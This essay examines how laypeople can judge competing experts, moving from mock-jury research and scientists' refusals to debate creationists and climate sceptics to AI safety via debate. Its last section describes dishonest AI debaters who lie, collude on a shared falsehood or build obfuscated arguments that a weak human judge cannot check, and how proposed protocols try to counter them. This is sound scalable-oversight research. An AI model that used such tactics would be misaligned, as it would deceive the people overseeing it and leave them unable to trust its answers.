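Levett and Kovera asked whether an opposing expert can help jurors recognise unsound expert evidence, which cross-examination often fails to do. Their participants read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied how sound his evidence was and whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who addressed his methods, or one who did not.

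When a prosecution expert testified, the participants gave more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's evidence was sound and whether or not the prosecution expert had addressed the methods behind it. An objection that identified a real flaw did the defence expert no more harm than one that missed it. The participants seem to have become suspicious of expert evidence generally. Dillon notes that Levett and Kovera studied the question again in 2009 and again found "strong evidence" of general scepticism and "limited evidence" that jurors became more sensitive to quality.

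Some of this scepticism is reasonable. If two experts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a juror who assumed that experts in the field are reliable should reconsider. But he should still lose more confidence in the expert whose work is bad. General scepticism also favours one side. In Levett and Kovera's trial, it cancelled the effect of the defence's expert evidence but not of the prosecution's other evidence. In the solvent case, the worker needs the jury to believe Keller, so the company may win if jurors discount both toxicologists equally. Moss could bring this about by disagreeing with Keller, even if she didn't argue better.

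Kovera mentions one exception, a 2015 experiment with a colleague in which an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how they undermined its conclusions. Jurors then distinguished better evidence from worse. This suggests that a rebuttal can work if it teaches jurors enough to see for themselves that it succeeds, but few rebuttals do that.

### Complexity, credentials and delivery

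Dillon reports that mock jurors in Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) relied on the opposing experts' credentials when the testimony was highly complex. Salerno and colleagues describe related research in which complex language made jurors less likely to notice flaws in the evidence and more likely to consider how much an expert was paid and how often he testified. Two critics of this research point out that judges tell jurors to consider credentials, so the jurors weren't necessarily misbehaving. But complexity seems to make the experts' exchange less useful when jurors most need help. It also gives a side with an eminent witness and a poor study a reason to keep the testimony complicated.

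Credentials do not always matter this much. Cain and Smith (2025), in *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility*, asked 425 Americans to read about a man with schizophrenia who had killed someone and pleaded insanity. All of them read the same testimony from a forensic psychologist, who said the man had been incapable of rational thought. Half were told that she had a doctorate, more than 20 years of experience and about 4,000 assessments. The rest were told that she had a master's degree, two years of experience and about 100 assessments.

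The two psychologists scored 152 and 149 out of 200 for credibility, not a significant difference. Readers were slightly less willing to accept the insanity plea when the more qualified psychologist supported it, but this difference disappeared once Cain and Smith took account of readers' attitudes to the insanity defence. Those attitudes predicted the verdict much better than the psychologist's record did. The testimony took only about 45 seconds to read, and many participants could not remember the credentials afterwards, so this was a weak test of how much an expert's record can influence readers. The study still adds to the evidence that prior opinions influence how people respond to arguments.

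*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) also looked at delivery. Across three studies, 1,853 Americans read about a highway patrol officer accused of murder and an expert who had matched his DNA to the victim's car. In the third study, with 738 people, the expert always gave the same conclusion for the same reasons, but she or he spoke either clearly and confidently or hesitantly and informally, with a lot of "like".

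Readers found the clear explanation a little more satisfying (6.06 out of 7, against 5.67) and thought the clear speaker had more expertise. This is the kind of mistake Goldman warned about, since both speakers had displayed the same knowledge. Delivery had no significant overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues argue that it influenced them indirectly, because people who thought better of the expert voted guilty more often. But some readers may have thought better of the expert because they already believed the officer was guilty.

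In both 2025 studies, the expert had no opponent. A slightly smoother manner might matter more to a juror comparing Moss with Keller than to one who hears a single expert and can also rely on other evidence. Or the disagreement might leave the juror equally unimpressed by both experts, as in Levett and Kovera's trial.

### Judging juries without the right answer

Researchers can seldom check whether real juries reach the correct verdict. Boudreau and McCubbins quote the legal scholar Shari Diamond, who observes that there is no dependable "gold standard of truth" to compare a verdict with. If the jury believes Moss, nobody may ever find out whether the solvent damaged the worker's nerves.

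Each way around this problem has a drawback. Boudreau and McCubbins used maths problems, which have known answers but no witnesses, documents or sympathetic victims. Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the better study, but a well-designed study can still give the wrong answer, and a good study of rats might mislead people about a particular man's cancer. Other researchers compare juries' verdicts with judges' views. Juries and judges mostly agree, and Dillon notes that complex evidence doesn't reduce the agreement. He rightly gives this agreement little weight, because judges fall for many of the same fallacies and have similar trouble with statistics.

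The mock-jury studies measure how far jurors respond to the quality of evidence, not how often they reach the truth. They could underestimate real jurors, who hear days of testimony and know that their verdict matters. They could also overestimate them, because researchers usually build in flaws that they can describe in a sentence, and the flaws that two toxicologists still dispute at trial may be much subtler.

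Jurors often can't judge experts, and Dillon thinks that only people with expertise in a field can reliably judge claims within it. He would therefore give federal courts an office of scientists to decide some scientific questions before trial and testify during it. Jurors would then depend less on witnesses paid by the parties. But if a court's scientist contradicted Moss, the jurors would still be novices choosing between experts, though they would have a better reason to trust the court's.

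Ribeiro is more hopeful than sceptics who think laypeople can never justifiably choose between conflicting experts. He thinks the rule of law includes a norm of intellectual due process, under which a decision reached on arbitrary grounds is legally as well as epistemically unjustified. After examining proposals by Goldman, Brewer and the philosopher Ward Jones, he concedes that no criterion or set of criteria would let a non-expert choose rationally in every case. But he thinks the search for one is misguided, because what makes testimony reliable differs from one kind of testimony to another and can change over time within a single kind.

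The experiments support this answer to the sceptics' "never". Exchanging reasons greatly improved people's answers to easy problems, and a good cross-examination exposed a missing control group. The sceptics could reply that a juror also has to recognise which cases he can judge, and people are not always good at that. When the experimenter in Boudreau and McCubbins's study checked the speakers' answers only half the time, listeners lost money on difficult problems, although leaving them blank would have cost nothing.

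## Why some scientists decline public debates

Keller and Moss have to answer questions if they want a jury to hear their opinions, but a scientist invited to debate a creationist or an opponent of vaccines can say no, and many do. A refusal is awkward for a listener who judges experts by how they answer objections, because he has to decide whether the scientist has no answers or some other reason for staying away.

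The biologist Richard Dawkins told an interviewer that he won't debate people who believe the Earth is only a few thousand years old. According to The Christian Post's *Richard Dawkins explains why he doesn't debate Young Earth creationists* (2013), he credited the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould with the point that such people win as soon as a scientist agrees to appear, because they want "the oxygen of respectability".

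Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, decided against public debates after taking part in one on global warming in 2007. He wrote afterwards that such events were probably not worthwhile, because there was no time to examine a disputed point and there were too many spurious ones to rebut. In 2013 he gave an interview on a Fox Business programme but would not debate Roy Spencer, a climatologist who thinks models exaggerate future warming, and he left the set before Spencer came on.

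In June 2023 the podcaster Joe Rogan offered $100,000 to charity if the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez would debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, on Rogan's show with no time limit. Pledges from other people raised the total above $1 million. Hotez was willing to talk to Rogan on the show, but said that bringing Kennedy on would turn it into *The Jerry Springer Show*, a television programme known for its brawls.

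Schmidt worried mainly about time, Dawkins about status and Hotez about spectacle. A format that addresses one worry may not address the others. Rogan's offer of unlimited time, for example, would have partly answered Schmidt's complaint but not Dawkins's.

### The Gish gallop

Eugenie Scott, who ran the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, has always turned down formal debates with creationists. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) calls the usual format the "Gish Gallop", after Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research. The creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more false or misleading claims than anyone could answer in the time available.

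In one of Scott's examples, a creationist says that Gould denied that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. Gould's point was about how fast species change, not whether they evolve. The creationist can make the claim in one sentence, but the biologist has to explain what Gould meant, why the pace of evolution is a separate question, and why a famous scientist's opinion wouldn't settle the matter.

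Suppose a creationist and then a biologist each speak for 45 minutes, and a claim takes 15 seconds to make but 90 seconds to answer. The creationist can make 180 claims, and the biologist can answer 30 of them. A listener who counts unanswered claims will find 150 that the biologist left unaddressed. Scott describes the audience's reaction as "Yeah, but...", meaning that listeners may accept that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating but wonder why the biologist said nothing about polonium halos.

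The Gish gallop therefore makes the novice's best cue unreliable, because the biologist may leave points unanswered for lack of time rather than knowledge. It also exploits people's tendency, measured by Hackenburg and colleagues, to find speakers more persuasive when they make more claims.

Scott would accept a debate on a few narrow topics. On one topic the creationist would speak for ten minutes, the biologist would reply for five, and the creationist would have two more. On the next topic they would swap roles. This format helps because there are only so many claims to make about a narrow topic such as intermediate fossils, and because the biologist makes the claims half the time. The time limits alone don't solve the problem. At the pace assumed above, the creationist could make 40 claims in ten minutes and the biologist could answer only three of them in five minutes, which is a smaller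 share than before.

Scott reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused every offer to debate in this format. She takes this as a sign that the format works, though she is reporting on her opponents. She has often appeared with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt Gish and ask what his model predicted. In a later article, Scott adds that the setting should be neutral and that scientists must know the pseudoscience as well as the science.

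She also advises scientists who insist on a formal debate to attack creationism instead of defending evolution, for example by asking how every living thing could descend from the survivors on Noah's Ark. This is sensible advice for winning, but it suggests that the attacker has the advantage. If a biologist wins this way, listeners still can't tell how much of the win came from knowledge and how much from having the easier job.

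### What sharing a stage suggests

Dawkins's worry about respectability would remain even if the scientist had time to answer everything. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, explains this worry with higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how someone formed a belief or how reliable they are, not about the question itself. If two friends separately work out their share of a restaurant bill and get £34 and £36, each should become less confident in their answer, although the menu prices haven't changed. If one of them has a doctorate in mathematics and the sum is hard, the other should defer to her.

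Levy argues that an invitation to speak at a university is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, because the university has picked her out of many people. The evidence is stronger when the host is more selective and prestigious. Speaking from a soapbox is not evidence of this, because soapbox speakers pick themselves.

Suppose a university invites 5 per cent of the competent people who might speak on a subject and 0.5 per cent of the cranks. The likelihood ratio of an invitation is then 10, and a listener who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a climate sceptic was competent should raise it to 53 per cent before she speaks. A good reply from the audience may show that her argument is bad, but the invitation is still evidence that she is competent. If the listener learns that the university invited her because she is the dean's cousin, however, he should return to 10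 per cent. Levy concludes that argument is the wrong way to rebut higher-order evidence such as an invitation, and that it is often right to attack the speaker's funding or the host's motives instead.

According to Scott, creationist groups usually issue the debate invitations, often in a religious setting. Such a host gives the creationist speaker little credibility with outsiders. A scientist who agrees to debate him gives him more, because her presence suggests that his case is worth answering. Levy makes this point in a comment below his essay, noting that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists so they could say they had debated them.

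An invitation is evidence only that someone deserves a hearing, but a listener who can't judge the arguments may take it as evidence that she is right, especially if he sees two people at matching lecterns with equal time. Levy's argument also depends on the host already knowing that the speaker's view is false. That is a reasonable assumption about creationism but not about the solvent, where Moss could use the same argument to keep Keller off the stage.

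### What a refusal shows

One reply is that a refusal is evidence too. In 2009 Bruce Chapman, the president of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, asked Dawkins on a radio show why he wouldn't debate Stephen Meyer, one of the institute's writers. Dawkins said that he had never come across a serious scientific case for creationism and that debates lent it respectability. Meyer's website ran the headline *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won’t Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009). Levy concedes that a person denied a platform can point to the refusal as higher-order evidence for their own views. He thinks it is partly an empirical question whether a debate or a refusal confers more legitimacy, and that the answer may differ between issues.

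Peters and Nottelmann (2021) develop the objection in *Weighing the costs*. When a university excludes speakers, its members hear less criticism, so outsiders have some reason to trust its conclusions less, and the excluded speakers can say that politics decided the matter. They argue that Levy never weighs this harm against the one he describes. But their argument excludes anyone known to win debates by rhetoric instead of substance, so they are not defending the Gish gallop. They are also writing about universities that refuse a platform, whereas a scientist who declines to appear doesn't prevent anyone from speaking.

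Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate*, points out that the public can still disagree about a question scientists have settled, and worries that refusing to debate it will look like elitist disdain. Xin acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how refusals affect trust.

How much a scientist's refusal to debate should lower a novice's confidence in her depends on how often scientists refuse even when they have answers. Suppose a novice is 90 per cent confident that a biologist could answer a creationist's objections, and she declines an invitation to debate them in public. If biologists decline 80 per cent of such invitations when they have answers and 90 per cent when they don't, the novice's confidence should fall only to 89 per cent. If they decline 10 per cent when they have answers and 50 per cent when they don't, it should fall to 64 per cent.

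A scientist like Scott, who turns down every formal debate with creationists, therefore reveals very little by turning down the next one. The listener would learn more if Keller had debated several toxicologists and refused only Moss. The listener can also check whether the scientist has answered the same objections in print, and whether she would accept another format. The same questions apply to the Institute for Creation Research. Its refusal of Scott's format is informative only if it would have accepted had it expected to do well.

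Scott dismisses the fear that creationists will call scientists cowards for declining, because she thinks they will mostly be talking to their own supporters. That may have been true of a letter to a local newspaper in 1994, but Rogan made his offer to Hotez in front of millions of people.

### What audience votes show

The debate that put Schmidt off took place in New York in March 2007. The organiser, Intelligence Squared US, polled the audience on the motion "Global warming is not a crisis" before and after the debate. The atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, the biogeographer Philip Stott and the novelist Michael Crichton spoke for the motion, and Schmidt and two other climate scientists spoke against it.

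| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 30% | 46% |
| Against | 57% | 42% |
| Undecided | 13% | 12% |

Part of such a swing can come from chance, because the larger side has more people to lose. If one in five people on each side had switched at random, the motion would have gained 11 points and lost 6. But random switching would have put the motion ahead only if more than half of each side had switched, which is hard to believe, so the speakers for the motion probably persuaded more people.

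The vote doesn't show why opinion shifted. The audience may have liked Crichton's manner or thought Lindzen's arguments sounded better. Some people may have accepted everything Schmidt said about the climate and still decided that "crisis" was too strong a word. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds, since movements in opposite directions cancel out. Supporters can also inflate their side's gain by pretending to be undecided in the first vote.

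To tell from an audience's shift in opinion which speaker knew more, a listener would need to know how often audiences move towards the better-informed side. Who attends also matters. Scott describes church buses lined up outside debates on college campuses, and compares the biologist to the opponents that the Harlem Globetrotters, a basketball team famous for its tricks, bring along to beat, whose baskets nobody in the crowd notices.

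In February 2014 Bill Nye, the presenter of a children's science programme, debated the creationist Ken Ham at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky. The audience in the hall did not vote, but about 92 per cent of respondents to an online poll by Christian Today said that Nye had won. Anyone could vote in the poll, and the debate's large online audience included many of Nye's admirers. Later that month Ham announced that he had raised enough money to start building a replica of Noah's Ark, and said that the debate had helped. If he was right, the debate gave him much of what Gould said creationists want, despite the poll result.

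One exchange in the debate between Nye and Ham was still useful to novices. Asked what would change their minds, Nye said evidence and gave examples, while Ham said that nobody would ever convince him that the Bible was untrue. A listener can tell without knowing any geology that Ham's answer describes a self-sealing theory.

### Leaving a denier unanswered

Refusing has a drawback if the event goes ahead anyway. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch measured this drawback in six online experiments, published in 2019, with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five were about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants read about an invented disease and a vaccine against it, then heard or read an interview with someone who opposed the vaccine, for example because it was not 100 per cent safe.

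In one group, nobody replied to the opponent. In a second, an advocate for science gave the facts, such as how laboratories check each batch of the vaccine (a topic rebuttal). In a third, the advocate exposed the opponent's technique, in this case demanding a certainty that even aspirin can't offer (a technique rebuttal). A fourth group got both rebuttals. Participants reported their attitude to vaccination or climate action and their intention to act before and after. The table shows the pooled effects in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

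| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Advocate present, compared with absent | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both rebuttals, compared with one | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Rebuttals helped most among people who had little confidence in vaccines and among American conservatives, so there was no sign that they backfired. But in five of the six experiments, the discussion usually left people less favourable to vaccination, even with an advocate present. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend taking part unless refusing would get the event cancelled.

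Whether a scientist should accept a debate can depend on how likely the event is to go ahead without her. Suppose, for illustration, that a denier lowers support for a vaccine by 12 points if no one answers him and by 4 if a scientist does. A scientist who wants to limit the damage should then take part if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the event will happen anyway. If her presence would double the audience, as Nye's or Hotez's might, the chance would have to be above two in three.

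Later experiments mostly had similar results, though Schmid worked on these too. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly students, a mock television discussion about the same vaccine. In all three experiments, attitudes fell less when an advocate replied than when the advocates stayed silent, with a partial eta squared between 0.06 and 0.12. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, used written social media discussions in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. In the third, a polite rebuttal did better than no reply by 0.41 standard deviations on attitude and 0.37 on intention.

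These studies also bear on another of the scientists' worries, that audiences will take an equal panel as a sign of equal evidence. Schmid and colleagues varied whether three advocates faced three deniers or five advocates faced one denier. This made no reliable difference, although about four in five participants in the two larger experiments could recall the numbers, so people didn't seem to draw that conclusion. Yet a short warning beforehand that balanced discussions can mislead reduced the denier's influence on people's intentions, with or without a rebuttal. People may miss what the numbers imply until someone explains it.

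Schmid and Werner found that swearing and insults made a speaker seem less competent but hardly less persuasive. In their third experiment, a hostile rebuttal still worked better than silence, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This suggests that bad manners matter less than scientists fear, at least in writing, though it is only weak evidence about the effects of charm or fluency on stage.

None of the experiments tested a gallop, a rapid stream of misconceptions. In the mock television discussion, for example, the denier delivered two messages, and the advocate had a prepared answer to both. The NESS (2009), a sceptics' website, warns that even a good debater is vulnerable to a gallop, because each misconception takes longer to correct than to create. The experiments therefore probably overstate the benefit of turning up to an open-ended debate. They also measured opinions straight afterwards.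 *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024), a review of 65 articles, reports that findings diverge on the long-term effects of such interventions.

### Replies without a clock

A written exchange has no time limit, and readers can go back to check whether a reply answers the question. The website Skeptical Science has published more than 250 rebuttals of climate myths. Between November 2021 and July 2025, it asked visitors who arrived from Google to rate a true or false statement about the climate before and after reading a rebuttal. Skeptical Science's *Our new research is published* (2026) reports that belief in myths fell and that visitors who began with the least accurate views improved the most.

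Only 6,261 of the 858,016 visitors who saw the invitation (0.7 per cent) completed both surveys, and no comparison group read something else. People with the least accurate views also had the most room to improve. Some of the rebuttals also reduced belief in true statements, so even a careful written reply can make readers more doubtful in general, much as opposing experts did to Levett and Kovera's jurors.

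A larger written exchange began in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published a report of about 150 pages arguing that the harm from greenhouse gases is smaller than most scientists think. Spencer, whom Schmidt had declined to debate, wrote it with four others. The department invited public comments, and in early September more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a chapter-by-chapter response of more than 400 pages.

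The critics needed nearly three pages for every page they answered, so the imbalance behind the Gish gallop exists in writing too. But they had no page limit, and 85 people could divide the work. Objections about crop yields or sea level that one climate scientist couldn't have answered on stage went to people who studied those subjects.

A written exchange is more work for the reader. Few laypeople will read 550 pages of mostly esoteric material, and a reader who learns only that the critics wrote more has learned little. But readers can follow a single claim through both documents, which they could never do at a live debate. They can also look for misquotation. Several scientists whose papers the report cites, among them Zeke Hausfather, complained that it misrepresented their work, and a patient novice can sometimes check such a complaint against the original paper.

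In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such groups to have a balanced membership and open meetings. Although the ruling did not address climate science, it should still matter to a novice if Levy is right, because the department's choice of these five people was itself a reason to take them seriously, and the ruling weakens that reason in a way that 400 pages about the climate could not.

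## How debates between AI systems are meant to work for a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a form of debate in which the judge has to check only about one sentence. Most laypeople could do that, though few could read 550 pages about the climate and decide who was right. The aim was to train AI systems on tasks that people can't evaluate, since a system trained on people's approval may learn to give answers that only look good. Researchers now call this the problem of scalable oversight.

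In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. That system wins, and training adjusts both to win more often. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The hope is that it has learned to give answers it could defend.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The Gish gallop works on a debating stage because lying there is easier than refuting a lie, and the game's rules are meant to reverse that.

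### Narrowing a dispute to one number

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1. In a small version with invented figures, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 63. The right answer is 18, but the first debater, Alice, says 19. She must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the second debater, Bob, picks the half he thinks she has miscounted. They repeat this with that half, and so on, until one number is left.

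| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

Alice now has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge can see that it is 7 × 7, so Bob wins. Before that, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up. Alice could have hidden the error elsewhere, but if her total is false, at least one half must be false, so Bob always has something to dispute. Thirty halvings would be enough to narrow a billion numbers down to one.

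Most questions don't divide so neatly. In another of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each remark, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change his mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

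### What the judge checks and what he trusts

The judge has direct justification for believing that 49 is not prime. This doesn't prove that 18 is the right total, or even that 19 is wrong, since errors can cancel. Someone who counted 49 and forgot 53 would still get 18. The judge also has to reason about the debaters. If Alice's total had been right, she could have given correct counts at every step and would not have ended up defending 49.

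If Alice had said 18, the judge would have checked one number and trusted her about the other 63, because Bob could have led him to any of them and had every incentive to find a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe a debate as one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. When strong opponents choose the path, it is evidence about the whole tree.

This is a kind of indirect justification, but unlike Goldman's, it can't rest on one speaker knowing more, because the AI debaters are supposed to know the same amount. If the debaters are equal, the winner most likely won because its answer was easier to defend, so the judge can use the performance to choose an answer without deciding who is the better expert.

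Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves, but he can see who won and infer that the winner is probably the better player. This is closer to Goldman's inference than to AI debate. AI debate is more like their other Go example, in which two equally strong players settle which side has the better position by playing it out. In both examples the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas a judge of arguments has to decide who won.

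OpenAI's short 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Unlike witnesses, who each appear for one side, the AI debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They need to show only one flaw in the opponent's argument, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for points they leave unanswered. Under this rule, a biologist facing a Gish gallop could pick the worst of the creationist's 180 claims and ignore the rest.

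The rule is harder to apply when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them may not matter much. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They also worry that a judge may still believe a debater's emotionally powerful point after seeing that the debater was misleading about another.

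### What the debate requires

The debaters must be about equally able. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Developers can have a system debate a copy of itself, and can let each copy see the other's internal computations. If speaking first is an advantage, they can run the debate twice and swap the order. Nobody can copy a human expert like Moss, and the solvent company can hire a better speaker than the worker can afford.

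The debaters' interests must also be opposed. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, so he never does better by letting a winning lie pass. If the developers rewarded both for seeming honest, the two could agree on the same falsehood. Keller and Moss are opponents too, but they may have to work together next year. Opposition can also hinder AI debaters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. They prove that in some cases cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after a few mistakes, while opposed debaters can't learn them at all.

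Bob must be able to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people. Two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge could not, and each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. The honest player usually won these games. Keller and Moss's dispute may narrow to how much the healthy workmates matter, but neither can simply show the listener the answer, as Alice can by revealing a pixel.

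Finally, the judge must be reliable on the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it to one inference from three agreed premises, which the judge may be able to check without understanding the terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and the students who accepted circular explanations about nicotine are some reason for concern. They suggest using several judges, testing them, or learning which questions they can't judge. Mistakes matter more if the verdicts are also used to train the debaters. In Lechner and colleagues' worst cases, a few wrong verdicts lead to several times as many wrong answers.

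In theory the judge could still be very weak. If Alice speaks and Bob can't reply, the judge can settle questions that have a proof the judge can check. If Bob can reply, the judge can settle harder questions, where Alice has to find a statement that holds up against any reply Bob could make. Each further round lets the judge settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show that with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. But perfect play may require far more computation than any real debater can do.

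### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics problems under rules like these. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To counter this, an AI debater's opponent could question a copy of it saved when it made the statement. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

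They found no remedy for what they call an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to say which.

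Moss could do something similar. Suppose the solvent did damage the worker's nerves, and nobody has tested how fast his liver converts it into the harmful substance. Moss says that the worker's liver does this slowly, and that the solvent would not have harmed a man with a slow liver. At least one of these claims must be false, but Keller can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to extend such arguments indefinitely. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and asserts A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false. The debater then defends each with another pair of claims chosen the same way, and again only one claim in the new set is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

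Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,000 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, and he checks one step at random. That step is certain to be correct if the argument is sound, and has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct if it isn't. Finding it correct should raise his confidence in the argument only from 50 to 50.03 per cent. If he checked 500 steps and found them all correct, he should be 67 per cent confident.

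The judge can't rely on Bob to do better than chance. Like Fantl's amateurs, Bob would probably miss a flaw, so his failure to find one is little evidence that the argument is sound. Bob can claim there must be a mistake somewhere, but he could say the same of a sound argument. Honest arguments are also often long. In the physics debates, some had about 30 parts, with more than half still to be written out, and an error in any one of many parts could have ruined them.

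A judge might notice that Alice's argument looks contrived. Barnes and Christiano think this sign would work for RSA-2048, but they couldn't find a reliable one in the physics debates. An expert may sense that an argument takes an unnatural approach because she has solved many similar problems, but have no way to justify this to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

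### Asking the opponent for odds

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute.

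*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol that still narrows the debate to one part of a claim but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

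Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of its ten parts is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, the judge checks the part that Alice chooses. If she says Bob's estimate was too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says his estimate was too high. Bob has defended himself by admitting that he doesn't know where the mistake is, which would have lost him the original debate.

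Alice also earns a reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate of the whole claim, so she does better with a true answer when he estimates well. If Bob gives a low probability to something true, she can pursue it in later rounds. Eventually he has to contradict himself or face the judge. The stakes grow each round, so his final loss outweighs his earlier gains.

The method fails if Alice knows where the false part is. She could avoid it, say that Bob's estimate for a true part was too low, and gain 0.1 every time. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, Irving says that the opponent must know what the prover knows. Equal ability therefore matters as much as it did in 2018.

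The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on all ten parts, and Bob gives each part a 93 per cent chance of being true instead of 100. Each estimate is off by only 7 points, but if the parts are independent, his estimates imply that the whole claim has only a 48 per cent chance of being true. Alice can win little by attacking an error of 7 points. If the claim needed only six of the ten parts, the same estimates would leave it more than 99.9 per cent likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be *stable*, which means that small errors about the parts cause even smaller errors about the whole.

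Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average winnings whether or not her argument is stable, so instability gives the judge fewer useful answers but doesn't make the protocol less safe. However, they make arguments stable by treating many pieces of evidence as votes, which is safe only if the pieces are independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. Ten toxicologists who all copied one study would be counted as ten separate votes.

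Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that the protocol solves the examples in the 2020 report. She had assumed that a judge could avoid being misled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was recognising honest arguments that look the same. Her objection seems right, since a sound proof in which every step matters is as unstable as a fraudulent one. How much it matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open.

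### Sampling and sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave Bob a simpler job. Suppose Alice's claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a paper she is wrong about, and ten independent picks would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time.

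If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper among them could overturn her majority, and a random pick might have just a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses even if all 50 papers are good.

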